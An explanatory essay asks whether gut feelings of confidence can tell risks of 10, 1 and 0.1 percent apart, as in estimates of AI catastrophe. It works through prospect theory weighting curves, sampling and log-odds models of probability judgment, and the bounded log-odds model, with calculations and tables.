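# Can felt confidence distinguish small probabilities of catastrophe?

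## What must a feeling do to tell 1 percent from 10 or 0.1 percent?

Felt confidence is a person's sense of how sure they are of something, such as that they locked the front door or that a witness is lying. It usually comes without a number. When people are asked for one and have no past cases to count or agreed model to run, they may base it mostly on the feeling. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are often made this way, and published estimates differ widely. How much such numbers mean depends partly on how finely people can tell probabilities apart by feeling. Someone may feel that a disaster is unlikely and still be unable to tell from the feeling whether its probability is nearer 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

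In ordinary speech, people would call a risk of 10, 1 or 0.1 percent "unlikely", but the differences matter for decisions. The expected loss from a risk is its probability times the size of the loss, so for a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, the expected deaths are 800 million at 10 percent, 80 million at 1 percent and 8 million at 0.1 percent. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk but sacrifice half a percent of everything at stake. Anyone who goes by expected loss should take it at 10 or 1 percent and refuse it at 0.1 percent.

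A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Some theories identify credence with felt confidence, but the two can seem different. A woman who holds one of ten million lottery tickets has a credence of one in ten million that she will win, which she got by division. She need not feel a matching degree of confidence. Researchers who study felt confidence in the laboratory often ask people for a probability directly. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* covers one set-up in which observers make a perceptual decision and then mark, on a scale such as 0 to 100, how probable it is that they were right.

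A feeling or judgment has resolution if it differs reliably when the probabilities differ. (Forecasting research also uses "resolution" for one component of an accuracy score.) Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events given those probabilities occur. Either can exist without the other. If a batch of risks is split equally among probabilities of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, a forecaster who says 3.7 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, because on average 3.7 percent of the events will happen, but she has no resolution. A colleague who says 40, 20 and 5 percent for the three groups is badly calibrated, but anyone who knows his habits can correct his figures. Her forecasts can't be corrected this way because they are the same for every risk.

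*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) draws slightly different distinctions. It defines discrimination as giving different answers to unlike cases, consistency as giving similar answers to like cases, and correspondence as agreement with what turns out to be true. Resolution requires both discrimination and consistency. These distinctions help with one-off catastrophes because a researcher can test consistency by asking the same person twice, even though there is no run of outcomes against which to check calibration.

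### Three different tasks

Several things pass under the name of "telling small probabilities apart", and they are not equally hard.

One way to tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent is to compare the written numbers, which anyone who can read decimals can do. In many experiments on risk, the researcher shows people a gamble with its probability written out and watches what they choose. These experiments measure how people use a probability they are given.

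Another is judging which of two events is likelier, for instance death by lightning or death in a car crash. Nobody supplies the figures here, but the person needs only the order, which can survive a good deal of distortion. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* makes this point about perception in general. A stimulus physically five times as large as another may look ten times as large in one setting and only twice as large in the next. This distortion is a serious problem for somebody who wants the ratio, but not for somebody who only wants to know which is larger.

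Another task is to put a number on a single feeling. The person has only one event in mind, with no other to compare it to, and has to know which probability matches a feeling of that strength. This is like saying how many kilograms a suitcase weighs, rather than which of two suitcases is heavier. The question about gut feelings is whether people can do this, and evidence from easier tasks bears on it only indirectly. If people could not even rank a 1 percent event above a 0.1 percent event, their feelings could hardly give the right figure for either. Ranking them correctly would be much weaker evidence that people can also give the right figures. Odd choices between gambles with stated probabilities may come from how people value money or dislike risk, rather than from a fault in the feeling.

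### A small risk is a near-certainty

A 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe is the same as 99.9 percent confidence that no catastrophe will happen. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning for forensic use, recommends looking at the chance of being wrong when a probability is close to 1. Going from 99.0 to 99.9 percent confidence adds only 0.9 points, but it cuts the chance of being wrong from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so an error should be far more surprising at 99.9 percent.

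Restating a small chance of disaster as near-certainty that all will be well lets us draw on a large body of evidence, because psychologists have studied near-certainty on questions whose answers they can look up. If people who feel 99.9 percent sure are right 98 percent of the time, they have mistaken 2 percent risks for 0.1 percent ones. But although the two framings are arithmetically equivalent, "How likely is disaster?" and "How sure are you that all will be well?" may call up somewhat different feelings in the same person, and findings about near-certainty apply only to the extent that those feelings match.

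### Why the scale matters

The gap between 10 percent and 1 percent is 9 percentage points, and the gap between 1 percent and 0.1 percent is 0.9 points. The two gaps are nearly equal when measured in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability.

| Probability of the event | Confidence that it does not happen | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
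| 1% | 99% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

The gaps are now 2.40 and 2.31, almost the same.

A given piece of evidence shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability, which is not true of percentages. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add to the log odds. D'Agostini's example uses two kinds of box, one holding only white balls and the other holding one white ball and twelve black. A white ball is thirteen times as likely to come from the first kind, so drawing one multiplies the odds on that kind by 13. Somebody who began at 1 percent should move to about 12 percent, and somebody who began at 0.1 percent to about 1.3 percent. The first person has moved nine times as far as the second in percentage points, but both have moved 2.56 in log odds.

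D'Agostini thinks that feelings behave this way too. He argues that nobody feels much difference between events at 44, 50 and 56 percent, but that events at 1, 7 and 13 percent would surprise us to quite different degrees, even though both sets are spaced six points apart. He relies on the reader's own experience for this rather than on measurement.

### Gap and noise

Whether a feeling can tell two probabilities apart depends on the gap between them and on how much the feeling wobbles. Suppose that felt confidence is a reading on some inner scale, and that the reading for a given probability varies from one occasion to the next in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Call the standard deviation of that distribution the noise. Then

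separation = gap ÷ noise.

Now let a person take one reading for each of two events and pick the event with the higher reading. Each reading carries its own error, and if the errors are independent the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √2 times the noise. The chance of picking the event that really is likelier is therefore

accuracy = Φ(separation ÷ √2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. With no separation the accuracy is 50 percent, a coin toss. It takes a separation of about 2.3 to reach 95 percent.

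The noise values in the next table are illustrative. They show how much turns on the scale.

| Noise | Accuracy, 10% against 1% | Accuracy, 1% against 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 90% | 55% |
| 1 percentage point | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1 unit of log odds | 95% | 95% |
| 2 units of log odds | 80% | 79% |

If a feeling of confidence has noise of 5 percentage points at every probability, a person can tell 10 percent from 1 percent fairly well but is nearly guessing between 1 percent and 0.1 percent. If the noise is instead one unit of log odds, the two comparisons are about equally easy. Noise of that size is still substantial, since a person whose reading should be 1 percent would get one between about 0.4 and 2.7 percent only two times in three.

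These accuracies are for ranking two events. Putting a number on one feeling is harder, even with the same noise. Suppose the true probability is 1 percent and a person has to choose between 10, 1 and 0.1 percent by taking whichever is nearest to a single reading. She is right about 76 percent of the time if the noise is one unit of log odds, but only about 35 percent of the time if it is 5 percentage points, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Both figures rest on the generous assumption that she knows exactly which readings go with which probabilities.

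### How noisy are probability judgments?

The most optimistic claim comes from wartime codebreaking. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's statistical assistant, describes the units Turing used to measure evidence. A ban is a factor of ten in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban, a factor of about 1.26. Good writes that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive directly. Since 10 percent and 1 percent are 10.4 decibans apart, and 1 percent and 0.1 percent are 10.0 apart, a feeling that sensitive would easily distinguish 1 percent from either of the others.

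Good reports no experiment to support his claim. Cultural Cognition's *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* objects that it is an empirical claim about cognition, supported only by the codebreakers' long experience. That experience counts for something, but the codebreakers were specialists who handled the same kind of evidence every day, and the claim concerns a change in evidence, not the absolute level of a belief. D'Agostini also puts "human resolution" at about a tenth of a power of ten, but he reads this off a table of probabilities that stops at 1 percent and doesn't test it.

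Repeated judgments suggest lower accuracy. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which Skånér, Strender and Bring asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two answers to the same case differed by up to 10 points in 62 percent of the repeats, by 11 to 20 points in 25 percent, and by more than 20 points in 13 percent. If the errors are roughly normal, that implies noise of about 8 points in each answer. The same amount of noise across the whole percentage scale would lower the accuracies to about 79 and 53 percent.

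But an error of 8 points cannot apply across the whole scale, because a reading of 0.1 percent would then fall below zero almost half the time. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues had people answer each question three times, and the answers varied most around 50 percent and least near 0 and 100. They propose that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining a few instances and counting how many contain the event. With N instances, the variance of the proportion is p(1−p)/N. Fitting this model to the answers gave an N between about 3 and 7. Three of the experiments asked about English weather, and the fourth asked about one-off future events such as an early general election in Britain.

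On this model, smaller probabilities are harder to tell apart even though the noise shrinks near zero. The noise falls roughly with the square root of the probability, while the gap between a probability and one a tenth its size falls in proportion to the probability itself. Someone who imagines six futures will find no catastrophe in any of them 53 percent of the time if the probability is 10 percent, 94 percent of the time if it is 1 percent, and 99.4 percent of the time if it is 0.1 percent. If she ranks two risks by how many catastrophes she imagines for each, and tosses a coin to break ties, she will be right about 71 percent of the time when comparing 10 percent with 1 percent, and about 53 percent of the time when comparing 1 percent with 0.1 percent.

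Sundh and colleagues add a further step to the model: people seem to know that a small sample can mislead, so they adjust their estimates away from the extremes. With the values fitted to the future-events experiment, a person who imagined no instances of an event would answer about 4 percent. The average answers for true values of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent would be about 4, 5 and 13 percent. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data, since the experiments were not designed to test probabilities as low as 0.1 percent. People may also judge a rare disaster by argument, without picturing cases. Still, the model shows how someone could answer a few percent simply because they had failed to imagine the event.

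*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares models in which the mind registers all probabilities with equal precision against models with more precision near 0 and 1, as on a log-odds scale. When 86 people judged the percentage of dots of one colour in a display, they overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones, and only the models with uneven precision reproduced that pattern. Those models also did clearly better on 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people. They did only marginally better on the prices that 75 people put on gambles, so those data are inconclusive. *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (Bedi, 2025) instead attributes the distortions to noisy inference about a quantity that cannot go below 0 or above 1.

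Even the log-odds models that Tong and colleagues favour do not give the equal gaps of the simple calculation. A pure log-odds scale runs to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, which would require unlimited precision there, so these models set a floor by adding a small constant to p and to 1−p before taking the logarithm. If the constant were 0.01 (an illustrative value), the gap between 10 percent and 1 percent would shrink from 2.40 to 1.80, and the gap between 1 percent and 0.1 percent from 2.31 to 0.61. With noise of one unit, the accuracies would be 90 and 67 percent. How well anyone separates the two smallest figures depends heavily on where the floor is, and it may be in a different place for a feeling about the future than for dots on a screen or odds printed on a gamble.

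## How far do decisions shrink the differences between small probabilities?

Researchers can use people's choices between gambles with stated odds to work out each probability's decision weight, which is how much that probability counts in the choice. If people treat a 1 percent chance of a loss the way someone who weighed losses strictly by their probability would treat a 4 percent chance, its decision weight is 4 percent. Compression occurs when the ratio between two decision weights is smaller than the ratio between the two probabilities, for instance when one risk is ten times as likely as another but gets only four times the weight.

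### How gambles reveal a weight

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, replaced the probability with a weight. For a gamble that pays or costs an amount x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, their rule is

value of the gamble = w(p) × v(x),

where v is the value a person puts on the amount and w is the probability weighting function.

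Their evidence came from hypothetical choices, most of them put to students and faculty in Israel, with sums in Israeli pounds. Of 66 people, 86 percent preferred a 90 percent chance of winning 3,000 to a 45 percent chance of winning 6,000. The researchers then divided both probabilities by 450, giving a 0.2 percent chance of 3,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of 6,000. This time, 73 percent of 66 people preferred the chance at the larger prize. Under expected utility theory, dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change anyone's preference. One chance was still twice the other, but that difference mattered less to people when both chances were tiny.

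With losses the preferences flipped. Seventy percent would rather face a 0.2 percent chance of losing 3,000 than a 0.1 percent chance of losing 6,000. On the rule above, that choice implies

w(0.001) ÷ w(0.002) > v(−3,000) ÷ v(−6,000).

If losing 6,000 is at most twice as bad as losing 3,000, the right-hand side is at least one half. The 0.1 percent chance then gets more than half the weight of the 0.2 percent chance, so the ratio between the weights is smaller than the twofold ratio between the probabilities.

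A few choices like these give only inequalities. To trace the whole curve, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 56 gambles to 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven, more closely spaced, narrowed the range. The midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected was the certainty equivalent, the sure sum the student treated as equal to the gamble. The median student treated a 10 percent chance of losing $200 like a sure loss of $23, and a 1 percent chance like a sure loss of $3. The differences shrank much more for gains. A 10 percent chance of winning $200 was worth $20 and a 1 percent chance was worth $10, so making the win ten times less likely only halved the certainty equivalent.

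Converting a price to a weight requires an assumption about v. Tversky and Kahneman fitted a power function with a median exponent of 0.88, so that doubling a loss makes it about 1.84 times as bad. The weight is then the ratio of the price to the stake, raised to the power 0.88, which gives about 15 percent for the $23 answer and 2.5 percent for the $3 answer. A different v would give different weights, but *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* reports tests that use patterns of preference to reveal how the curve bends, whatever v is. The curve was concave below a probability of about 40 percent, so that each added point of probability increased the weight by less than the one before, and convex above that.

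The resulting curve is an inverse S, steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between. In the estimates that Prelec (1998) reviews in *The Probability Weighting Function*, it lies above the true probabilities up to about one third and below them after that. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, explain that the ends are steep because an event has more impact when it turns an impossibility into a possibility. Kahneman and Tversky borrow an example from Richard Zeckhauser, in which someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both remove a one-in-six chance of death.

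### The weights at 10, 1 and 0.1 percent

Tversky and Kahneman summarised their curve in a formula with one adjustable number, g:

w(p) = p^g ÷ (p^g + (1−p)^g)^(1/g).

When g is 1, the weight equals the probability, and the curve bends more as g falls. The median student had a g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Risks of catastrophe are losses, so the relevant value is 0.69. For a 1 percent risk, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum, 1.0348, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508, and 0.0417 ÷ 1.0508 is 0.0397, a weight of 4.0 percent. The same steps give a weight of 17 percent for a 10 percent risk and 0.84 percent for a 0.1 percent risk. The 10 percent risk is 100 times as likely as the 0.1 percent risk but gets only about 20 times the weight.

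Whether the differences shrink depends on the measure. The ratio between each risk and the next smaller one falls from 10 to a little over 4, and the gaps in log odds fall from 2.40 and 2.31 to about 1.6 each. But the gaps in percentage points grow, from 9 to 13 between the two larger risks and from 0.9 to 3.1 between the two smaller ones. The order of the risks never changes, because the function always increases. A smaller ratio also isn't necessarily harder to notice.

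Gonzalez and Wu (1999) separated two features of the curve that the 1992 formula ties together. Goyal and Miyapuram (2019), in *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice Under Risk*, describe them as discriminability, which is how strongly weights respond to changes in probability, and attractiveness, which is how high the curve runs overall. They use the formula

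w(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ).

The weight divided by one minus the weight equals δ multiplied by the γth power of the odds. In log odds, then, γ multiplies every gap by the same factor, and δ shifts all the weights by the same amount, leaving the gaps unchanged. A person can therefore overweight every small risk heavily and still respond fully to the differences among them. A low δ could also bring the weights of small risks back to roughly the right level while the gaps between them remain much too small.

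Goyal and Miyapuram repeated the 1992 gambles with 24 university students in India. For losses, they estimated γ at 0.53 and δ at 0.84, so each gap in log odds shrank to about half its size. On their fitted curve, probabilities of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent have weights of about 21, 6.9 and 2.1 percent, a tenfold range. Part of the difference from the twentyfold range arises because they fitted the curve directly to price divided by stake, without a value function.

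The value function also affects decisions. With the 1992 weights and an exponent of 0.88, a person would pay up to 13.4 percent of the sum at stake to remove a 10 percent risk, 2.6 percent to remove a 1 percent risk, and 0.44 percent to remove a 0.1 percent risk. These payments span a factor of 30, so the value function undoes part of the compression. Judged by expected loss, the earlier precaution that costs half a percent of everything at stake should be refused when the risk is 0.1 percent. This person would also refuse it, but only narrowly. If she valued losses in proportion to their size, she would pay up to 0.84 percent and accept it.

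### What the experiments cover below 1 percent

The smallest probability in the 1992 experiment was 1 percent, and only four gambles used it. Tversky and Kahneman describe their formula as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. The weight of 0.84 percent for a 0.1 percent risk is therefore an extrapolation, since 0.1 percent is a tenth of the smallest probability they tested and a fiftieth of the lower end of that range.

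Even at 1 percent the data are thin, with four gambles, two of them losses. The median student gave up $3 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $200, but $14 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $400. These answers imply weights of 2.5 and 5.2 percent, while the formula gives 4.0 percent. Individual answers also varied between sessions. For the six gambles that students saw in more than one session, the correlation between their two prices averaged 0.55.

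Other formulas that look much the same in the middle of the range come apart near zero. Prelec derived his from axioms about preferences rather than by fitting a convenient curve:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

He plots its behaviour at small probabilities with α at 0.65. The next table puts that version beside the two from 1992.

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman, losses (g = 0.69) | Tversky and Kahneman, gains (g = 0.61) | Prelec (α = 0.65) |
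|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.0% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Largest weight ÷ smallest | 20 | 13 | 6 |

All three give similar weights at 10 percent. At 0.1 percent the highest weight is more than three times the lowest, and at one in a million Prelec's formula gives 0.40 percent while the 1992 formula for losses gives 0.007 percent. The formulas differ partly in how compression changes as risks get smaller. Near zero, the 1992 formula always turns a tenfold drop in probability into roughly a fivefold drop in weight, while Prelec's compresses differences more strongly as the probability falls. Prelec wanted to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are really no different from one, and in his formula doubling a one-in-a-million chance raises the weight by only about 20 percent.

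Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper includes choices at around 0.1 percent, but they cannot decide between the formulas. Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 pounds for certain and a 0.1 percent chance of losing 5,000, and 83 percent took the sure loss. With the 1992 value function, that choice means the 0.1 percent chance had a weight above 0.23 percent. The formulas give weights of 0.84 and 3.0 percent, so both are consistent with the choice. Most people therefore overweighted the risk, but the answers don't show by how much.

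Decision weights may also not follow any smooth curve near zero. Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that highly unlikely events are "either ignored or overweighted", and they repeated the point in 1992. In the 1979 paper, they explained that people simplify a gamble before they evaluate it, and may discard a very improbable outcome, giving it no weight. If people keep the outcome, there may be a minimum weight they can give it, which would make the curve jump from zero to that minimum. An average can hide this jump. Suppose that half of a group ignores a 0.1 percent risk and the other half gives it a weight of 1.7 percent. The average weight is about 0.85 percent, almost exactly what the 1992 formula predicts, although no one in the group gives the risk that weight.

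A similar but milder pattern appears in the 1992 data. Most of the students avoided gambles with a small chance of a loss, as the curve predicts, but 3 of the 25 mostly accepted them.

Larger stakes don't seem to eliminate the overweighting. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata with students in Beijing, who in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, the students priced a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value. The method may account for part of that high price, since people tend to ask more for a gamble when they name a selling price than when they choose between it and sure amounts. The experiment also tested a chance of winning rather than a risk of loss, and that chance was fifty times as likely as the smallest risk considered here.

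### Rare events learned from experience

People often learn about risks from experience, without being told the probabilities. Goyal and Miyapuram describe the research that began with such choices, including that of Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in which people sample the options and see the outcomes before they decide. These people choose as though they give rare events too little weight, whereas people given printed odds usually choose as though they give them too much. This difference is known as the description–experience gap. A meta-analysis of many such studies by Wulff and colleagues (2018) also found that people weight probabilities differently in experience and description.

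Small samples explain some of the gap. Suppose a hundred people each draw 20 times from an option with a 1 percent chance of a loss. About 82 of them will never see the loss, and about 17 will see it once, a frequency of 5 percent. The average frequency across the group is right, but most people have grounds to ignore the risk and a minority have grounds to think it is five times its true size. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once, a person needs 29 draws if its probability is 10 percent, 299 if it is 1 percent and 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent. Experience is therefore a very poor way to learn the difference between the two smaller risks.

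Small samples may not be the full explanation. In a second experiment, Goyal and Miyapuram gave another 24 students the same gambles and added feedback. The probabilities were still on the screen, so the students didn't need to estimate them from a sample. Now the students tended to underweight small probabilities of gain, and they underweighted probabilities of loss throughout the range. Goyal and Miyapuram conclude that feedback changed how the students weighted the probabilities when choosing. Some students may also have begun to doubt the stated 5 percent after seeing a 5 percent event fail to occur several times in a row. Each group had only 24 students, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

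An unprecedented catastrophe does not fit either kind of experiment well. Nobody can state its odds as reliably as those of a laboratory gamble, and nobody has a sample that includes it. People have lived through many years without it, which resembles drawing repeatedly from an option whose bad outcome has yet to appear, and this would lead them to neglect the risk. But they also read and hear descriptions of the catastrophe, sometimes with an estimate of its probability. Someone who has the outcome vividly in mind is less likely to ignore it, and the findings on description suggest that people who do consider it will give it more weight than its probability warrants. Some people in a population could therefore neglect the risk while others overweight it.

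A theoretical model adds a reason to think that ordinary dangers are a poor guide. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, imagines someone who repeatedly comes to a patch of grass that may hide a snake, without knowing how often it does. She can cross and find out whether there is a snake, or take a long detour and learn nothing. Her best policy over a lifetime is to keep crossing as long as crossing goes well, and if she ever stops, she does so right after a bite. From then on she gathers no more evidence, so her estimate stays high enough to justify the detour. Suppose the detour is a loss of 1 unit, a bite is a loss of 100, and an uneventful crossing is no loss. The detour is worthwhile only if the chance of a bite is above 1 percent, so a learner who has stopped crossing must have an estimate of at least 1 percent, even if the true chance is 0.1 percent. Someone who starts with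 a high estimate may never cross, and so never get the evidence to correct it.

The bite in De Lara's story is painful but not lethal, so the survivor becomes cautious and overestimates the risk. Anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone has never experienced one, so a high estimate has to come from argument or fear.

### Overweighting is different from overestimating

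Kahneman and Tversky assumed that participants accepted the stated 0.1 percent chance of losing 5,000 pounds. Those who chose to lose 5 pounds for certain overweighted the risk, because it counted for more in their choice than its probability warranted. They did not have to overestimate it, which would mean believing that the probability was higher than it was. People can do both at once, and outside the laboratory both may add to the impact of a rare event.

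Kahneman and Tversky insist that decision weights are not measures of belief. A person who knows that a coin is fair believes that heads has a probability of 50 percent, and shows it by being equally willing to bet on heads or tails. Yet the 1992 formula for gains gives a 50 percent chance a weight of 42 percent. If the weights were her beliefs, she would think heads and tails together had a probability of 84 percent. The weights can break the rules of probability even when her beliefs are consistent, because they describe how the chances affect her choices.

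The curve shows how people respond when they read a probability such as "0.1 percent", but someone asked for the probability of a catastrophe has no number to read. This is the main limit on what we can learn from the curve about felt confidence.

Fox and Tversky described decisions with a two-stage model, which Goyal and Miyapuram call the belief-based account. A person first judges an event's probability, q, and then gives the event a weight in the decision, w(q), as prospect theory describes. Overestimation happens at the first stage, when q is higher than the true probability, and overweighting happens at the second, when w(q) is higher than q.

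Compression at one stage adds to compression at the other. To see how much each might contribute, take the average answers that the sampling model of Sundh and colleagues gave when stretched beyond its data to these three probabilities. Feeding those answers into the 1992 formula for losses gives this:

| True probability | Judged probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% |
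| 0.1% | 4% | 10% |

In this illustration, judgment shrinks the hundredfold range to about threefold, and decision weighting then shrinks it to twofold. Nearly all the shrinkage happens in judgment, the stage that experiments with printed odds leave out. Even if someone judged all three probabilities correctly, weighting would still shrink the range to twentyfold.

It is hard to infer from people's choices what probability they assign to a risk. Suppose that a woman acts as though a risk had a weight of 4 percent. She may believe that its probability is 1 percent and overweight it, as the median student did in 1992, or she may believe that it is 4 percent and give it exactly that weight. She would make the same choice in both cases, so an observer has to ask her separately what she believes the probability is.

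The same confusion could arise within one person. In principle, stating a probability involves only the first stage, not the weighting function. But a person who is unsure what she believes may ask herself how much she would give up to be safe. If she took the answer as her probability, the weighting would affect her belief. With the 1992 weights and value function, she would report risks of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent as roughly 13, 2.6 and 0.44 percent.

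## Does shrinking a difference make it impossible to detect?

The 1992 weighting curve shrinks the ratios between risks of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent but keeps the risks in order. Each probability has its own weight, so anyone who knew the curve could work out the probability from the weight. A curve that always rises loses no information by itself, even where it is nearly flat.

Differences become undetectable for reasons other than shrinking. Noise can hide them, or there can be a floor below which all probabilities feel the same. People may also round a feeling to one of a few categories, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so that neighbouring probabilities fall into the same one.

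A person's scale can therefore be distorted and still sensitive to differences. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, 22 people watched a relative frequency change from display to display and reported its value in the last one. Most of them overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, yet every person's answers correlated with the true values at more than 0.71. That correlation covers the whole range, so it is weak evidence about sensitivity in the lowest 1 or 2 percent.

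### Noise before and after the shrinking

Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, showed that one simple formula fits the distortions in many kinds of task. They fitted it to 20 sets of data from 12 studies, including choices between gambles, estimates of how often each letter occurs in written English, and judgments of whether a faint signal was present. The formula is a straight line in log odds:

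judged log odds = s × true log odds + (1−s) × log odds of the crossover point.

At the crossover point, people neither overestimate nor underestimate the probability. The share of each gap that remains after shrinking is s. This is another form of Gonzalez and Wu's weighting curve, with s in place of their γ.

Suppose that s is 0.5 and the crossover point is 40 percent. The log odds of 1 percent are −4.60 and those of 40 percent are −0.41. Their average is −2.50, which is a probability of 7.6 percent. The same calculation turns 10 percent into 21 percent and 0.1 percent into 2.5 percent. The gap in log odds between 10 percent and 1 percent falls from 2.40 to 1.20, and the gap between 1 percent and 0.1 percent falls from 2.31 to 1.16.

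Whether shrinking the gaps makes the risks harder to tell apart depends on where the noise arises. It may arise after the shrinking, for instance when a person tries to match a compressed feeling to a number. If this noise is one unit of log odds, the separation formula gives her about an 80 percent chance of ranking neighbouring risks correctly, compared with 95 percent without the shrinking. With three units, her chance falls to about 61 percent.

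The noise may also come before the shrinking, perhaps because she thinks of different examples each time she considers the risk. The curve then halves the noise along with the gap. With one unit of early noise, she is still right 95 percent of the time, the same as with no curve. So a person whose average answers bunch together may still be able to tell the risks apart. To find out, a researcher also has to know how much the person's answers vary when judging the same risk again.

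Correcting her answers for the curve, by turning 7.6 percent back into 1 percent, would not help tell the risks apart, because it would double both the gaps between her answers and any late noise.

Averaging repeated readings reduces the noise. With halved gaps and three units of late noise, averaging about 35 independent readings of each risk would raise her accuracy from 61 to 95 percent. Her readings are unlikely to be independent, since she relies on much the same memories and assumptions each time, so the real gain would be smaller.

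### A scale with a floor

The straight-line formula describes the data without explaining them, as Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, acknowledge. They replaced it with the bounded log-odds model, which assumes that people register probabilities on an internal scale of limited length. The model has four steps:

1. It converts the probability to log odds.
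2. It clips the result to an interval. Anything below the lower bound becomes the lower bound, and anything above the upper bound becomes the upper bound.
3. It stretches the interval over the internal scale, which runs from −Ψ to Ψ. The noise on this scale is the same size everywhere, so a wider interval means more noise for each unit of log odds.
4. It moves the reading towards an anchor, further if the reading is less reliable, and converts the result back to a probability.

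The second step can eliminate a difference. Suppose the lower bound is 2 percent. A 10 percent risk keeps its own reading, but risks of 1 and 0.1 percent both become 2 percent. Even after a thousand readings, a person with this lower bound could only guess which of the two smaller risks was more likely.

The fourth step complicates this. For gambles, the share of the reading that survives the move towards the anchor is

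1 ÷ (1 + κp(1−p)),

where κ sets the strength of the pull. The probability p appears here again, after the clipping, so two risks with the same clipped reading can still produce slightly different answers. Zhang and colleagues do not suppose that people secretly know p. The term p(1−p) stands in for a person's rough sense of how uncertain her reading is.

The next table compares the straight line, a bare floor at 2 percent, and the full bounded model. The full model has a lower bound above 10 percent, a Ψ of 3, a κ of 10 and an anchor at 50 percent. All values are illustrative, and the accuracies assume one unit of noise in the final answer.

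| | Straight line (s = 0.5) | Floor at 2% | Full bounded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for 10% | 21% | 10% | 17% |
| Answer for 1% | 7.6% | 2% | 6.1% |
| Answer for 0.1% | 2.5% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy, 10% against 1% | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Accuracy, 1% against 0.1% | 79% | 50% | 57% |

On the straight line, 1 percent is about as easy to tell from 0.1 percent as from 10 percent. Either kind of floor makes 1 percent far harder to tell from 0.1 percent. If the bounded model is right, someone might reliably feel the difference between 10 and 1 percent but have almost no feeling for the difference between 1 and 0.1 percent.

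Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 75 people, each of whom did two tasks with the same eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent. In one task, people compared 165 gambles with sure amounts, much as the students did in 1992, but only for gains. In the other, they saw between 200 and 600 black and white dots and marked the percentage of one colour on a bar. The researchers fitted twelve models, one for every combination of three scales, bounds or no bounds, and two versions of the pull towards the anchor. The bounded log-odds model came out best in both tasks. The comparison for gambles also included the ten participants from Gonzalez and Wu's experiment.

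The straight line fitted the average participant almost as well as the bounded model did. But the bounded model matched individuals' answers significantly better at 8 of the 11 probabilities for gambles and at 10 of the 11 for dots. Averages can hide a floor if different people have it in different places. About a tenth of the participants had the opposite distortion, underestimating small probabilities.

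The best-fitting bounds were surprisingly narrow, at about 16 and 80 percent for dots and 35 and 85 percent for gambles. Taken literally, they put 10, 1 and 0.1 percent all below the lower bound in both tasks. In the model, people therefore distinguished the smallest frequencies mainly by how reliable each reading seemed. The bounds do not imply that people reported 16 percent when they saw 1 percent of the dots in one colour, because the later steps of the model spread the clipped readings out again.

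Narrow bounds can make good use of a limited scale, because lumping the extremes together allows finer readings in the middle. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much information the internal readings carried about the true probabilities. The typical bounds came within 3 percent of the best possible result in both tasks. A scale stretched to cover 1 to 99 percent would have fallen short of the best by 17 percent for dots and 12 percent for gambles.

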